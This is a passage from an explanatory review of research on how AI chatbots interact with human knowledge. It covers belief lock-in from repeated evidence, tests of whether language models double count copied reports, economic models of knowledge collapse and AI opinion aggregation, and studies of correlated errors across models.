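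Qiu and colleagues had earlier tried a design in which simulated users questioned an AI tutor and added what they learned to a shared list of 100 statements, which the tutor then read. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the entire list, either research integrity or the thalamus, a part of the brain. But the list had a fixed length, so statements that users ranked low dropped off the end. When the researchers removed the limit, the effect disappeared. They concluded that the cutoff had caused the takeover and abandoned the design. The result may still be relevant to real archives and training sets, which also discard material, but it is not evidence for double counting.

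### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over one year through a third-party site. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. They then used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", from the rest, and arranged these in a tree running from broad categories to specific ideas.

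The main measure is based on the smallest branch of the tree that contains two concepts picked at random from users' messages. The score is 1 if pairs typically have nothing in common but the root of the tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. At 0.5, the shared branch typically holds about 2,300 of the 5.4 million concepts. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

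The simplest prediction was that diversity would fall over the year. It did among GPT-4 users, but among GPT-3.5 Turbo users the diversity of value-laden concepts rose, and two of the alternative measures also rose significantly. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that users may have been learning to do more with the models, which would widen the range of topics and counteract any narrowing of views.

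They also checked whether the trend bent suddenly on the days when a new version of a model replaced the old one. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on that day suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they had data for. The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch was fragile, since three of the other measures showed no significant change and one pointed upward. A separate analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, which controlled for language, length of conversation and other factors, found negative effects on all six measures, but only two of those effects were statistically significant.

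Even a solid result here would leave most of the argument untested. WildChat records what people talked about, and two users who take opposite sides on abortion contribute the same concept. A new model version can also change the conversation for reasons unrelated to the feedback loop, such as refusing more requests or handling some tasks better. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. Diversity could also fall because people are converging on the truth.

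### What the threshold depends on

The result depends heavily on how trust changes with the number of users. Qiu and colleagues call their condition weak because 100 people need trust values only slightly above 0.1, and a million need only about 0.001. But this assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence, so that a million people repeating a rumour make it 10,000 times as sure as a hundred would. The AI might instead divide a fixed amount of trust among its users, as in models that weight each group by its share of the population. If that total is 1, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, noting that a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

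An extension of the theorem covers trust that differs between people and drifts slowly, as long as the sum of λ₁λ₂ over all users stays safely above 1. If trust falls below the threshold, people in the model can recover. Starting from the ten billion units of round 200, a drop in trust from 0.11 to 0.09 would shrink the old echoes, and after roughly 150 more rounds real measurements would again make up most of what people believed. A scandal that made people somewhat more sceptical of chatbots could therefore slowly undo the lock-in.

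The model also assumes that nobody discounts a report for being a repeat. The best current language models can. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models 2,976 small puzzles about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources supplied three reports each, every report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated how much reports from the same source shared their errors. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are copies. For two cases in between, the correct values are 1.70 and 1.27, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both almost exactly. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as worth 2.9 independent reports.

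A blanket rule against repetition can't safely replace this skill. When Shao and colleagues told the models to count each source only once, the two strong models followed the instruction, and their answers became less accurate where the errors were unrelated.

The puzzles stated how the reports were related, but text on the web seldom does. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested models on false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims when the prompt contained one news report and 90 percent when it contained three identical reprints from different outlets. Adding a note that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model released in 2025, accepted 76 percent of the claims backed by three identical reports without the note and none with it. Also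 without the note, Gemini accepted all of the claims backed by three reports in different words. Rewording made the reports look more independent than they were. Chatbots reword almost everything they pass on, and when a language model rewrote 200 articles, the copy-detection software that Metales and colleagues used could not match any of them to its original.

The failure can build up within one conversation. Huang and colleagues gave small models a chain of eight reports that only repeated an earlier observation and so added no new evidence. The models' confidence still shifted by an amount that would take a belief from 50 to about 73 percent. Training them to use the stated origin of each report removed about nine-tenths of the shift. The training also helped in a simulated loop where a more confident model led more people to repeat its answer, but in both tests the prompts stated where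 every report came from.

Qiu and colleagues also leave out fact-checking and anything that models learn from sources other than people, and they leave open how these would interact with the loop. Both could supply outside evidence, which the model limits to one measurement per person per round. But the model also makes errors easier to correct in one respect, because its people never stop measuring. By round 200 each person is as confident as if they had made ten billion measurements and still makes another, whereas a real person who felt that sure would probably have stopped checking long before.

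## The case that good AI advice reduces the human learning it depends on

People may also stop checking because the AI is usually right. Someone who gets good advice from a chatbot about a tax return has less reason to study tax law, so other people lose what that person would have learned and passed on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this worry mathematically. In the model, shared knowledge can disappear even though people reason correctly, the AI's advice stays accurate, and nobody double counts evidence or flatters anyone.

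### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk they can bear.

People often learn something useful to others while solving their own problems. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system and also learns something that would help other engineers if it appeared on a public forum. The engineer is rewarded with the working system, but ignores the lesson's value to others when deciding how hard to work, because it adds only a tiny amount to what everyone knows and mostly benefits strangers. Economists call this kind of ignored effect on others an externality.

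Agentic AI, as the paper uses the term, gives advice tailored to the user's situation. When it supplies the fix, the engineer loses the main reason to make the effort, and without that effort has no lesson to share. This helps the engineer but leaves those who come later without the lesson.

### The equations

In each round, a new set of people estimates two numbers. One is the same for everybody and drifts over time, just as medical knowledge has to change when new diseases appear. The other differs from person to person. X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of a person's context-specific knowledge. S(p) is the chance that an estimate with precision p falls within one unit of the truth. That chance is 68 percent when p is 1 and 95 percent when p is 4.

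In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are that close. With the productivity of effort set to 1, a person's expected payoff is

S(X) × S(Y) − e^α/α, where Y = Y₀ + e + A.

Here e is the person's effort, Y₀ is what they know about their own case at the outset, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. The last term of the payoff is the cost of effort, with α greater than 1. People raise their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

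S(X) × s(Y) = e^(α−1),

where s is the slope of S. The left side increases with X, because knowing your own case is worth more if you understand the subject. It decreases with A, because S flattens out and someone who already has a precise answer gains little by refining it. General knowledge therefore encourages effort, and AI advice discourages it.

If N people pool what they learn, general knowledge changes according to

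1/X(t+1) = 1/[X(t) + N e(t)] + D,

where D is the variance of the drift. Effort adds to the stock of knowledge and drift wears it away. AI advice affects the stock only through effort. Nothing in the equations makes the advice less accurate when X falls, even though real models learn from human knowledge. After a collapse the advice is as precise as ever, but people no longer understand enough to make use of it.

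### When knowledge collapses

A steady state is a level of general knowledge, X, that stays the same from round to round. Zero is always a steady state, called knowledge collapse, because without general knowledge people gain nothing from effort and so make none. Whether a community's knowledge can decline to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1). An elasticity of 4 means that when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1 percent, effort falls by about 4 percent.

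An elasticity of 4 is also the dividing line between a small stock that recovers and one that keeps shrinking. When X is small, S(X) is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2), while the effort needed to offset the drift is proportional to X². If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to half, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

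When the elasticity is below 4, there are two steady states, zero and a positive level of knowledge, and any community that starts with some knowledge reaches the positive one. More accurate advice lowers that level, but never to zero. When the elasticity is above 4 and A is below a threshold, zero and a high level of knowledge are both stable, with a tipping point between them. A community that starts above the tipping point reaches the high level, and one that starts below it falls to zero. Once A passes the threshold, zero is the only steady state.

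A numerical example shows how abrupt the collapse can be. Suppose the elasticity is 5, 100,000 people pool what they learn, Y₀ is 1 and D is 0.1. With advice of precision 1, general knowledge settles at about 2.0 as long as it starts above a tipping point of 0.08. At a precision of 1.1, it settles at 1.3 and the tipping point rises to 0.2. At about 1.15, the settling level and the tipping point meet near 0.6, and with any better advice knowledge falls to zero.

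*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) finds the same pattern in a separate model of people's capacity to adapt. In the model, when AI use is below a critical intensity, this capacity either settles at a high level or collapses, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. Above that intensity, it always collapses. The model also covers AI that encourages exploration, which has the opposite effect on capacity.

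### Why more accurate advice can leave people worse off

Long-run damage doesn't require a high elasticity. The table uses an elasticity of 1 and 100 people, with Y₀ and D as before.

| Precision of AI advice | Effort (no AI = 100) | General estimate right | Context-specific estimate right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99% | 73% | 72% |
| 3 | 13 | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 67% | 99.7% | 67% |
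| 12 | 0.03 | 38% | almost 100% | 38% |

These are long-run figures. When advice of precision 8 first arrives, people still have the general knowledge that earlier rounds built up, and 99 percent of their decisions succeed. The success rate takes about a dozen rounds to fall below the 72 percent that people managed without AI. A trial that measured only the first users would show a large benefit.

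Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on Y₀, the long-run payoff rises with A up to some point (which may be zero) and falls beyond it. Each improvement in advice helps people directly, but it helps less as the advice approaches certainty. It also reduces their effort, and the resulting loss of general knowledge does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarcer.

Pooling knowledge among more people (a larger N) always raises the payoff of the high-knowledge steady state. Each person's effort informs more people, and the added general knowledge encourages further effort. In the example, pooling among 1,000 people instead of 100 raises the success rate at precision 8 from 67 to 92 percent. But at precision 12, even the larger community succeeds only 69 percent of the time. The highest precision a large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of N. The model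 also assumes that people's errors about the general number are independent. If they were correlated, adding people would soon stop helping.

AI could also improve the pooling by summarising what many people have learned. The paper lets N grow exponentially with A and finds that general knowledge still vanishes in the limit if each extra unit of precision multiplies N by less than e^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity. That factor is about 1.6 at an elasticity of 1 and about 12 at an elasticity of 5.

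Some of the harm may fall on the users themselves. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people whose effort builds the skill they use in later tasks. In this model, more AI assistance can lower their long-run productivity even if nobody else depends on what they learn. The paper cites a trial in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored 17 percent lower on a later test. Those who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand still learned, so the loss seems to depend on how people use the help.

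### Limiting the precision of advice

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could cap the precision of AI advice by adding random noise to it. The regulator would set the cap at the level that gives the highest long-run payoff, which the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls the "sweet spot". If general knowledge has already fallen too low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people's own efforts had rebuilt that knowledge.

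This plan has limits even inside the model. A ban works only if X is still above the tipping point that would apply without any AI. The proof also compares policies by their average payoff over an infinite future, so losses from going without advice during the ban don't affect the comparison. The best precision can also be close to the collapse threshold. In very large communities, the ratio of the two approaches 1/α. The paper presents this as a safety margin, but the threshold exists only if α is below 1.25, so the ratio is above 0.8. A regulator who set the cap a quarter too high would therefore cause a collapse.

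Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that anyone could enforce such a cap. No developer wants to degrade its own product, accuracy is hard to define in a rule, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in a limit. They think restrictions within single professions are more realistic, but they mainly favor strengthening the pooling of validated human knowledge. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, reaches a similar view by arguing that the economy already pays for private prediction but neglects replication and public reasoning. He wants public institutions that reward people for checking claims. Pooling is safer than a cap because too much of it does no harm in the model.

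### AI that makes discoveries

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its weakest assumption and point to AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist. AI discoveries that proof checkers can confirm are also counterexamples.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated the objection with an extension on synthetic data, by which they mean new information that AI generates without human effort. It adds a constant c to the stock in every round:

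1/X(t+1) = 1/[X(t) + N e(t) + c] + D.

Zero is then no longer a steady state, because c arrives even without human effort. General knowledge still falls as advice improves, but the effect on the payoff can be small. In the example with an elasticity of 1, people without AI add about 20 units of precision per round. If AI discoveries add one unit, the general estimate is right 90 percent of the time even with no human effort. The success rate peaks at about 93 percent and then falls no lower than 90 percent, however accurate the advice becomes. A modest supply of discoveries therefore removes most of the harm in this example, though it would remove less if drift were faster.

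The extension keeps AI's own contribution, c, fixed while its advice improves. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, that contribution depends on the AI's accuracy. They add that AI may also help people share more of what they learn, such as by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. If these effects are strong enough, general knowledge rises as AI improves, so even the result that better advice erodes it no longer holds.

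### Effort that the reward does not explain

Doctors and engineers study to solve the case in front of them, but Kallel and El Louadi argue that licensing, liability, reputation and curiosity also sustain their effort. They also argue that the collapse result depends on an elasticity of effort that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that professional standards can make effort less elastic.

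This objection can mean two things. If people respond to the reward but only weakly, the trap at zero disappears, but the erosion in the table remains. If some effort continues whatever the AI offers, that effort acts like the constant c. In the same example, a twentieth of the original effort would be enough to hold the general estimate at 90 percent.

People also differ in their elasticity. When knowledge is near zero, those with the lowest elasticity supply almost all the remaining effort, so even a small group with an elasticity below 4 prevents knowledge from disappearing entirely, though it may not sustain much.

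Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the response by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. Their elasticity measures how effort responds to AI accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to how effort responds to the reward for it. These two responses can differ greatly. In the table, effort falls by more than 99 percent at an elasticity of 1, where no trap exists. A steep drop in public contributions, such as Stack Overflow's, would therefore be compatible with either version of the model.

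They also expect AI advice to get worse once shared knowledge has declined, and regard this as the model's most distinctive prediction. But the prediction comes from their own simplified account, in which AI draws on the shared stock of knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues hold the accuracy of AI advice, A, fixed, so advice that stayed accurate would not refute their model. A better test is what people do with the time they save. In the model, effort has only one use, but if people moved on to harder problems and published what they found, general knowledge could grow.

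Another extension loosens the link between private and public learning. Effort e adds e^β to general knowledge instead of e, and collapse becomes a stable trap only if the elasticity exceeds 4/β, which is 8 at β = 0.5. At β = 0 the public contribution no longer depends on how much effort people make, and the mechanism fails. In the equations β is the same for everyone and nobody chooses it, although the paper's introduction describes this extension as people choosing the direction of their learning.

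Another assumption is that advice about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. That seems too strong, since a patient can benefit from the right tablet without understanding pharmacology. If such advice has any value on its own, some effort is worthwhile even when X is zero, so zero is no longer a steady state. General knowledge can still decline, but people keep whatever benefit the advice provides on its own.

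### Older experts

Everyone in the model lives for one round and has the same motives. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older specialists who no longer work mainly for the private reward. The essay draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that grandmothers' help with raising children shaped the evolution of human longevity. Older experts do something similar for knowledge by teaching, correcting and maintaining standards for the benefit of others. Robbins notes that their contribution would enter the equation as synthetic data does, so zero would no longer be a steady state.

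But today's older experts learned their subjects before they could ask an AI, and their successors will be people who are now beginners. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models this succession in the workplace. In the model, beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work for and later train beginners themselves. When machines take over entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, so some beginners learn from weaker experts instead. Output rises at once, but later growth can slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

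In Ide's model, beginners can't buy a place with a top expert because they have no savings and can't borrow against what they will learn. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The outcome reverses if AI saves the best experts so much time that they take on more beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but direct evidence on who now trains whom is scarce. Overlapping generations therefore rule out total collapse only as long as each generation of experts still trains the next.

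## The case that speed and centralisation decide the outcome

Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, who helped build the knowledge-collapse model, have also studied a belief loop in which effort plays no part. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each person gets one piece of evidence at the start and none afterward, so what people end up believing depends only on how their opinions mix. The result depends on how fast the AI takes in new opinions and whether one system serves everyone.

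### Learning by averaging

The model builds on a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. In each round, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of those they listen to, who may include themselves. If p(t) is the list of opinions in round t, and each row of the table T holds the weights one person gives to everybody, then

p(t) = T p(t − 1).

If opinions can travel from anyone to anyone else, and don't just swap back and forth, everyone ends up agreeing. They settle on a weighted average of their starting opinions, and each person's weight is their influence. People gain influence when influential people listen to them, and Google uses a similar principle to rank web pages.

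People who follow this rule double count, because they don't notice that what they hear may partly reflect what they said earlier. The rule can still lead to the truth. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) assumes that starting opinions have independent errors, and proves that the consensus approaches the truth as a society grows if, and only if, the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Repetition makes people more confident in the lock-in model, but opinions in this model carry no stated confidence, so repetition can only change whose opinion counts most.

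Suppose everyone in a town gives half their attention to their own opinion and half to one newspaper columnist, who listens equally to everybody. The columnist ends up with about a third of the influence, however large the town is. If a single person is typically off by 10, a million people will typically be off by about 3.3. More generally, Golub and Jackson show that learning fails if a small group keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention, even indirectly, as the society grows. They also note that how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right.

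A chatbot that everybody consults gets the same kind of attention as the columnist. But in this model the chatbot has no evidence of its own, so its influence passes to the people whose opinions it repeats.

### Adding the aggregator

Acemoglu and colleagues describe the AI with three quantities. The training weights α(i) add up to 1 and measure how much each person's opinion counts in the training data. The reliance β(i) is the weight that person i gives to the AI's answer. The parameter ρ is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps in each round, so a high ρ means slow updating. The AI's answer a and the opinion of person i then change as follows:

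a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) × [average of opinions, using the training weights]

p(i, t+1) = (1 − β(i)) × [average of those i listens to] + β(i) a(t).

The AI's first answer is the weighted average of people's starting opinions, and people talk among themselves for one round before they hear it. Because everyone's evidence is equally good, the plain average of the starting opinions is the best estimate available. The learning gap is the distance between that estimate and the eventual consensus.

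The consensus has an exact formula. Let w be the influence of the AI's first answer and v the list of people's influences. A person gains influence from the AI, through training, and from the people who listen to them. So v must satisfy

v = (1 − ρ) w α + v (I − B) T,

where I is the identity matrix and B is the matrix with the reliance values on its diagonal. Solving this gives v = wz, with

z = (1 − ρ) α [I − (I − B) T]⁻¹.

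Since all the influences add up to 1, w is 1/(1 + sum of z), and

consensus = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + sum of z).

This is the paper's first theorem. The term α p(0) is the AI's first answer, and the term with z covers everything that reaches people through conversation and later updates.

### A majority, a minority and one chatbot

Most of the paper concerns two groups that talk mainly among themselves. Homophily, h, measures how much more likely people are to listen to a member of their own group than to a member of the other. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and h is 5, people in the majority give ten elevenths of their attention to their own group, and people in the minority give five sevenths to theirs. For simplicity, everyone in the majority starts with the opinion 1 and everyone in the minority with 0. A fair average is then 2/3, and a learning gap of 0.1 is a tenth of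 the initial difference between the groups.

Without AI, the majority's share of influence, s, is the value at which the attention passing in each direction balances: s × 1/11 = (1 − s) × 2/7. This gives s = 22/29, or 0.759, so the gap is 0.092. The majority has disproportionate influence because its members hear so little from outside the group.

Now add an AI on which both groups rely with a weight of 0.2, and which gives the majority a training weight of 2/3, its share of the population. With slow updating (ρ = 0.9), z is (0.361, 0.139). The opinions after one round of talk are 10/11 in the majority and 2/7 in the minority, so the consensus is

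(0.667 + 0.361 × 0.909 + 0.139 × 0.286) / 1.5 = 0.690,

and the gap falls to 0.023. With fast updating (ρ = 0.1), the same calculation gives a consensus of 0.723 and a gap of 0.057. Both are improvements, but slow updating helps more.

Slow updating does more harm if the training weights are bad. With a training weight of 0.9 on the majority, the gap rises to 0.198 under slow updating and 0.146 under fast updating. This is because the AI shifts the majority's influence on the consensus from 0.759, the value it would have had anyway, towards the training weight. In this example, the influence moves 75 percent of the way under slow updating and 39 percent under fast updating. A slow AI's output stays close to its first answer, which was formed before people had mixed their opinions, so the developer's choice of weights matters more. A fast AI soon picks up the distortion that conversation within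 the groups has already produced.

If the developer knows the network and how much people rely on the AI, a wider range of weights on the majority reduces the gap under fast updating than under slow updating. In this example, any weight between 0.28 and 0.76 reduces the gap under fast updating, compared with 0.51 to 0.76 under slow. With a weight of 0.52, fast updating would close the gap completely.

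### The threshold theorem

Developers don't know these things exactly, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that reduce the gap in every environment they consider. They fix the relative size of the groups, but let homophily vary over a range and let each group's reliance take any value between 0 and 1. The homophily range must start above twice the ratio of majority to minority and extend beyond twenty times that ratio. They prove that there is a threshold ρ* below which, when updating is fast, essentially no training weight helps in all the environments, and above which an interval of weights does. The proof also shows that this threshold is at least one half.

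The value of ρ* can be much higher. It is about 0.98 when the majority is twice the size of the minority and homophily is between 5 and 41. The AI may then replace only 2 percent of its answer per round, so replacing half of it would take about 34 rounds. Even the "slow" updating in the worked example would be too fast in this case.

This result arises because the groups rely on the AI unequally, as the table shows. Uncertainty about homophily alone would not produce it. If both groups rely on the AI equally, training weights that match the population reduce the gap at any speed and any level of homophily, because the consensus lies between the fair average and the consensus that would have formed without AI.

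| Training weight on majority | Reliance of majority / minority | Homophily | Gap without AI | Gap, fast (ρ = 0.1) | Gap, slow (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 5 | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 5 | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.198 |
| 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.6 | 5 | 0.092 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| 0.67 | 0.6 / 0.05 | 41 | 0.128 | 0.296 | 0.120 |

In the third row, the minority replaces much of its own information with that of an AI that mostly repeats the majority, while the majority hardly listens to the AI. In the last row, the majority follows the AI and the minority ignores it. The minority keeps its opinion for a long time and pulls the majority towards that opinion through the AI, so the consensus overshoots in the minority's favour. No single training weight can guard against both problems when the AI quickly takes in people's current beliefs.

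This is a reasonable worry, because groups do differ in how much they use chatbots. But the theorem's definition of "robust" is very demanding. A training weight doesn't qualify if it makes things slightly worse in one extreme case, such as a majority that relies on the AI almost completely and a minority that never uses it, even if it helps in every likely case. The theorem therefore doesn't show that fast updating does harm on average.

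### Tilting the training data

The paper also considers training data that favour one side, for groups that rely equally on the AI. If the weight on the majority exceeds r²/(r² + 1), where r is the ratio of majority to minority, the AI always widens the gap, and the gap grows with homophily. This threshold is 0.8 when the majority is twice the size of the minority. It is the most influence that segregation alone could give the majority, so an AI with a higher weight is more skewed than even the most segregated network.

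Favouring the minority in training can correct the imbalance, but only at moderate homophily. If the majority in the example gets a training weight of 0.4, with a reliance of 0.2 and fast updating, the AI halves the gap to 0.046 at a homophily of 5. At 1.2, the groups mix so well that little needs correcting, and the AI raises the gap from 0.013 to 0.042. At 41, it overcorrects and raises the gap from 0.128 to 0.190. A developer who reweights data to help an underrepresented group therefore needs to know how separate the groups are.

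### One global system or several local ones

The case against centralisation uses a version of the model with two topics. Each group has first-hand evidence about one topic, as a farming region might about soil and a port about shipping. Each topic has a local aggregator that trains only on the group with evidence about that topic, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators always do better than no aggregator, on both topics and at any updating speed. They also prove that replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

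In this version the truth on each topic is 1, and people without evidence start at 0. With the groups from the worked example and no AI, the gaps are 0.24 on the majority's topic and 0.76 on the minority's. A slow global aggregator with population weights and a reliance of 0.2 raises the first gap to 0.31 and lowers the second to 0.69. Slow local aggregators, with a reliance of 0.2 in the group that has the evidence and 0.1 in the other, reduce the gaps to 0.07 and 0.26.

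The global aggregator uses the same weights for both topics, so more influence for one group means less for the other, and the two gaps always add up to 1. The gaps under local aggregators add up to less than 1, so at least one of them must be smaller than the corresponding global gap.

This depends on the global system giving each source the same weight on every topic, which large language models don't do. A language model learns about soil mainly from people who know about soil, through the selection effect that Abreu and colleagues studied. If a single model drew on the farmers for one topic and the port for the other, and people trusted it in the same pattern, it would give the same results as the two local aggregators. The theorem's model also treats ignorance as a firm opinion of 0, whereas people who know nothing about soil seldom write about it. So the theorem is a good argument for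 weighting sources by what they know, but a weaker one for having many separate systems.

### What a learning gap leaves out

A learning gap measures how unevenly opinions were pooled, which may have little to do with how wrong people are. If errors are independent, as the model assumes, uneven weights on large groups hardly matter. With 2,000 people in the majority and 1,000 in the minority, each typically off by 10, the group averages usually differ by only about 0.4, so a gap of 0.092 amounts to an error of about 0.04.

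The gap matters only if the groups are small or their members share errors. But if members share errors, the plain average is no longer the right target. Suppose the true value is 100, the minority has it right, and the majority believes 110 because its members read the same newspaper. Population weights and slow updating bring the consensus to 106.9, which is nearly perfect by the model's standard because the plain average is 106.7. An AI that favoured the minority would bring people closer to the truth, but any consensus below 106.7 would be an overcorrection by that standard.

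The lack of fresh evidence matters even more for the argument about speed. Slow updating works well in the model because the AI's first answer draws on all the evidence there will ever be, before conversation has distorted it. As ρ approaches 1, the outcome depends only on that first answer. If the facts then changed and everybody's opinion changed with them, an AI with ρ = 0.9 would take about seven rounds to move halfway to the new opinion, while one with ρ = 0.1 would move nine-tenths of the way in one round.

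In other models, people keep receiving new evidence. *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi and Jadbabaie, 2011) analyses one in which people receive a private signal every round, update on it correctly and then average the result with their neighbours' beliefs. Under weak conditions, they all learn the truth, even if no one could have learned it from their own signals alone. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) extends this kind of model to people who combine beliefs in different and changing ways. Neither paper includes an AI, but they show that averaging is much less dangerous when people keep observing the world.

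The formula given earlier from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* implies that more retraining is better, because a developer who retrains twice as often brings the model close to the real data in half the time. The paper extends this result to feedback in general. Even if clicks on a platform depend 90 percent on how the platform ranks its items and 10 percent on their quality, suitably controlled retraining still ends up ranking by quality. Without any real data, the model stays where it started, however often the developer retrains it.

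Results on speed are more mixed in research on predictions that change what they predict. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares releasing a model after every small update with collecting more data between releases. Frequent releases work well if the model barely changes the data it learns from. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that if the model changes the data a lot, collecting more between releases leads to a stable model faster. This agrees with Acemoglu and colleagues about strong feedback. But a stable model is only one that further retraining would not change, and it can still be wrong.

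### An aggregator that only averages

The AI in the model never reasons, checks a claim or picks the most common answer. Real chatbots do all three to some extent, so they can remove errors that averaging would keep, or add errors that nobody in the population had.

Added errors are especially harmful when beliefs aren't anchored to evidence. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, point out that under DeGroot's rule, a small constant bias in what people hear makes their opinions drift without limit. In the worked example, if every update added a bias of one unit to the pooled opinion, everyone's beliefs would shift by 0.16 units per round under fast updating and 0.07 under slow updating, for as long as the loop ran.

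A single participant who never changes their mind can also lead the whole network to adopt their opinion. To limit this, Amir and colleagues propose a modified rule under which people keep their previous opinion if it is close enough to their neighbours' average, and otherwise move only as far as they must to be close enough. A stubborn participant then misleads only the people within a certain distance in the network. But the proof requires a limit on how many neighbours anyone can have, and a chatbot that everyone consults has everyone as a neighbour.

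### How fast real chatbots update

A round in the model is the time people take to hear one another's opinions and adjust their own. Nobody knows how long that is, and the value of ρ depends on it. Suppose retraining replaces half of a chatbot's answer on some question every six months. Then ρ is about 0.974 if people adjust their opinions weekly, which is below the example's threshold of 0.98, and about 0.996 if they adjust daily, which is above it.

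Old training text also slows updating. If a developer trains each year's model on everything written so far, the newest year supplies only about a tenth of the text once the archive covers ten years. But old errors also stay in the archive. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* calculates how slowly they fade when developers keep all the text that earlier models generated. If half of the data added in each round is real, the total number of rounds must quadruple to halve the remaining error.

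A chatbot that uses live search to answer from this morning's web pages has a ρ near zero for that answer, even if its developer last retrained it a year ago. Its effective training weights then depend on which pages the search engine ranks highly, and those rankings can change daily. In the model, such a chatbot could only return people's latest opinions to them faster, because there is nothing else to find. A real search can also find a measurement made yesterday, which a slowly updated AI would not have.

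## Whether the errors of people and models are independent

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask a different chatbot or a person. The second opinion helps only if it tends to be wrong on different questions from the first. Measurements so far suggest that a person gives a better second opinion than another chatbot, though people and models also make some of the same mistakes.

### Models that share wrong answers

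In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60 percent. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33 percent. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

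More accurate models shared more of their errors. In the paper's regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74 percent. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, so switching providers does little to get an independent answer.

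The third dataset came from a task closer to real use, in which 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from Kim and colleagues' own ratings correlated at about 0.65. That is probably somewhat too high, because an odd human rating shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction. In a simulated job market where 20 employers each used a different model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent, though some of the applicants who got no interview may have been a poor fit.

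Stronger models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier models from different providers as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8 percent, that means when one judge is wrong, a second judge is also wrong about 60 percent of the time.

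Different models' errors are correlated even on questions that don't list possible answers. This matters because a multiple-choice test shows every model the same tempting wrong answers, which might create agreement that wouldn't arise in ordinary use. On the estimation questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič used, the correlation was 0.59, so thirty answers from different models give about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

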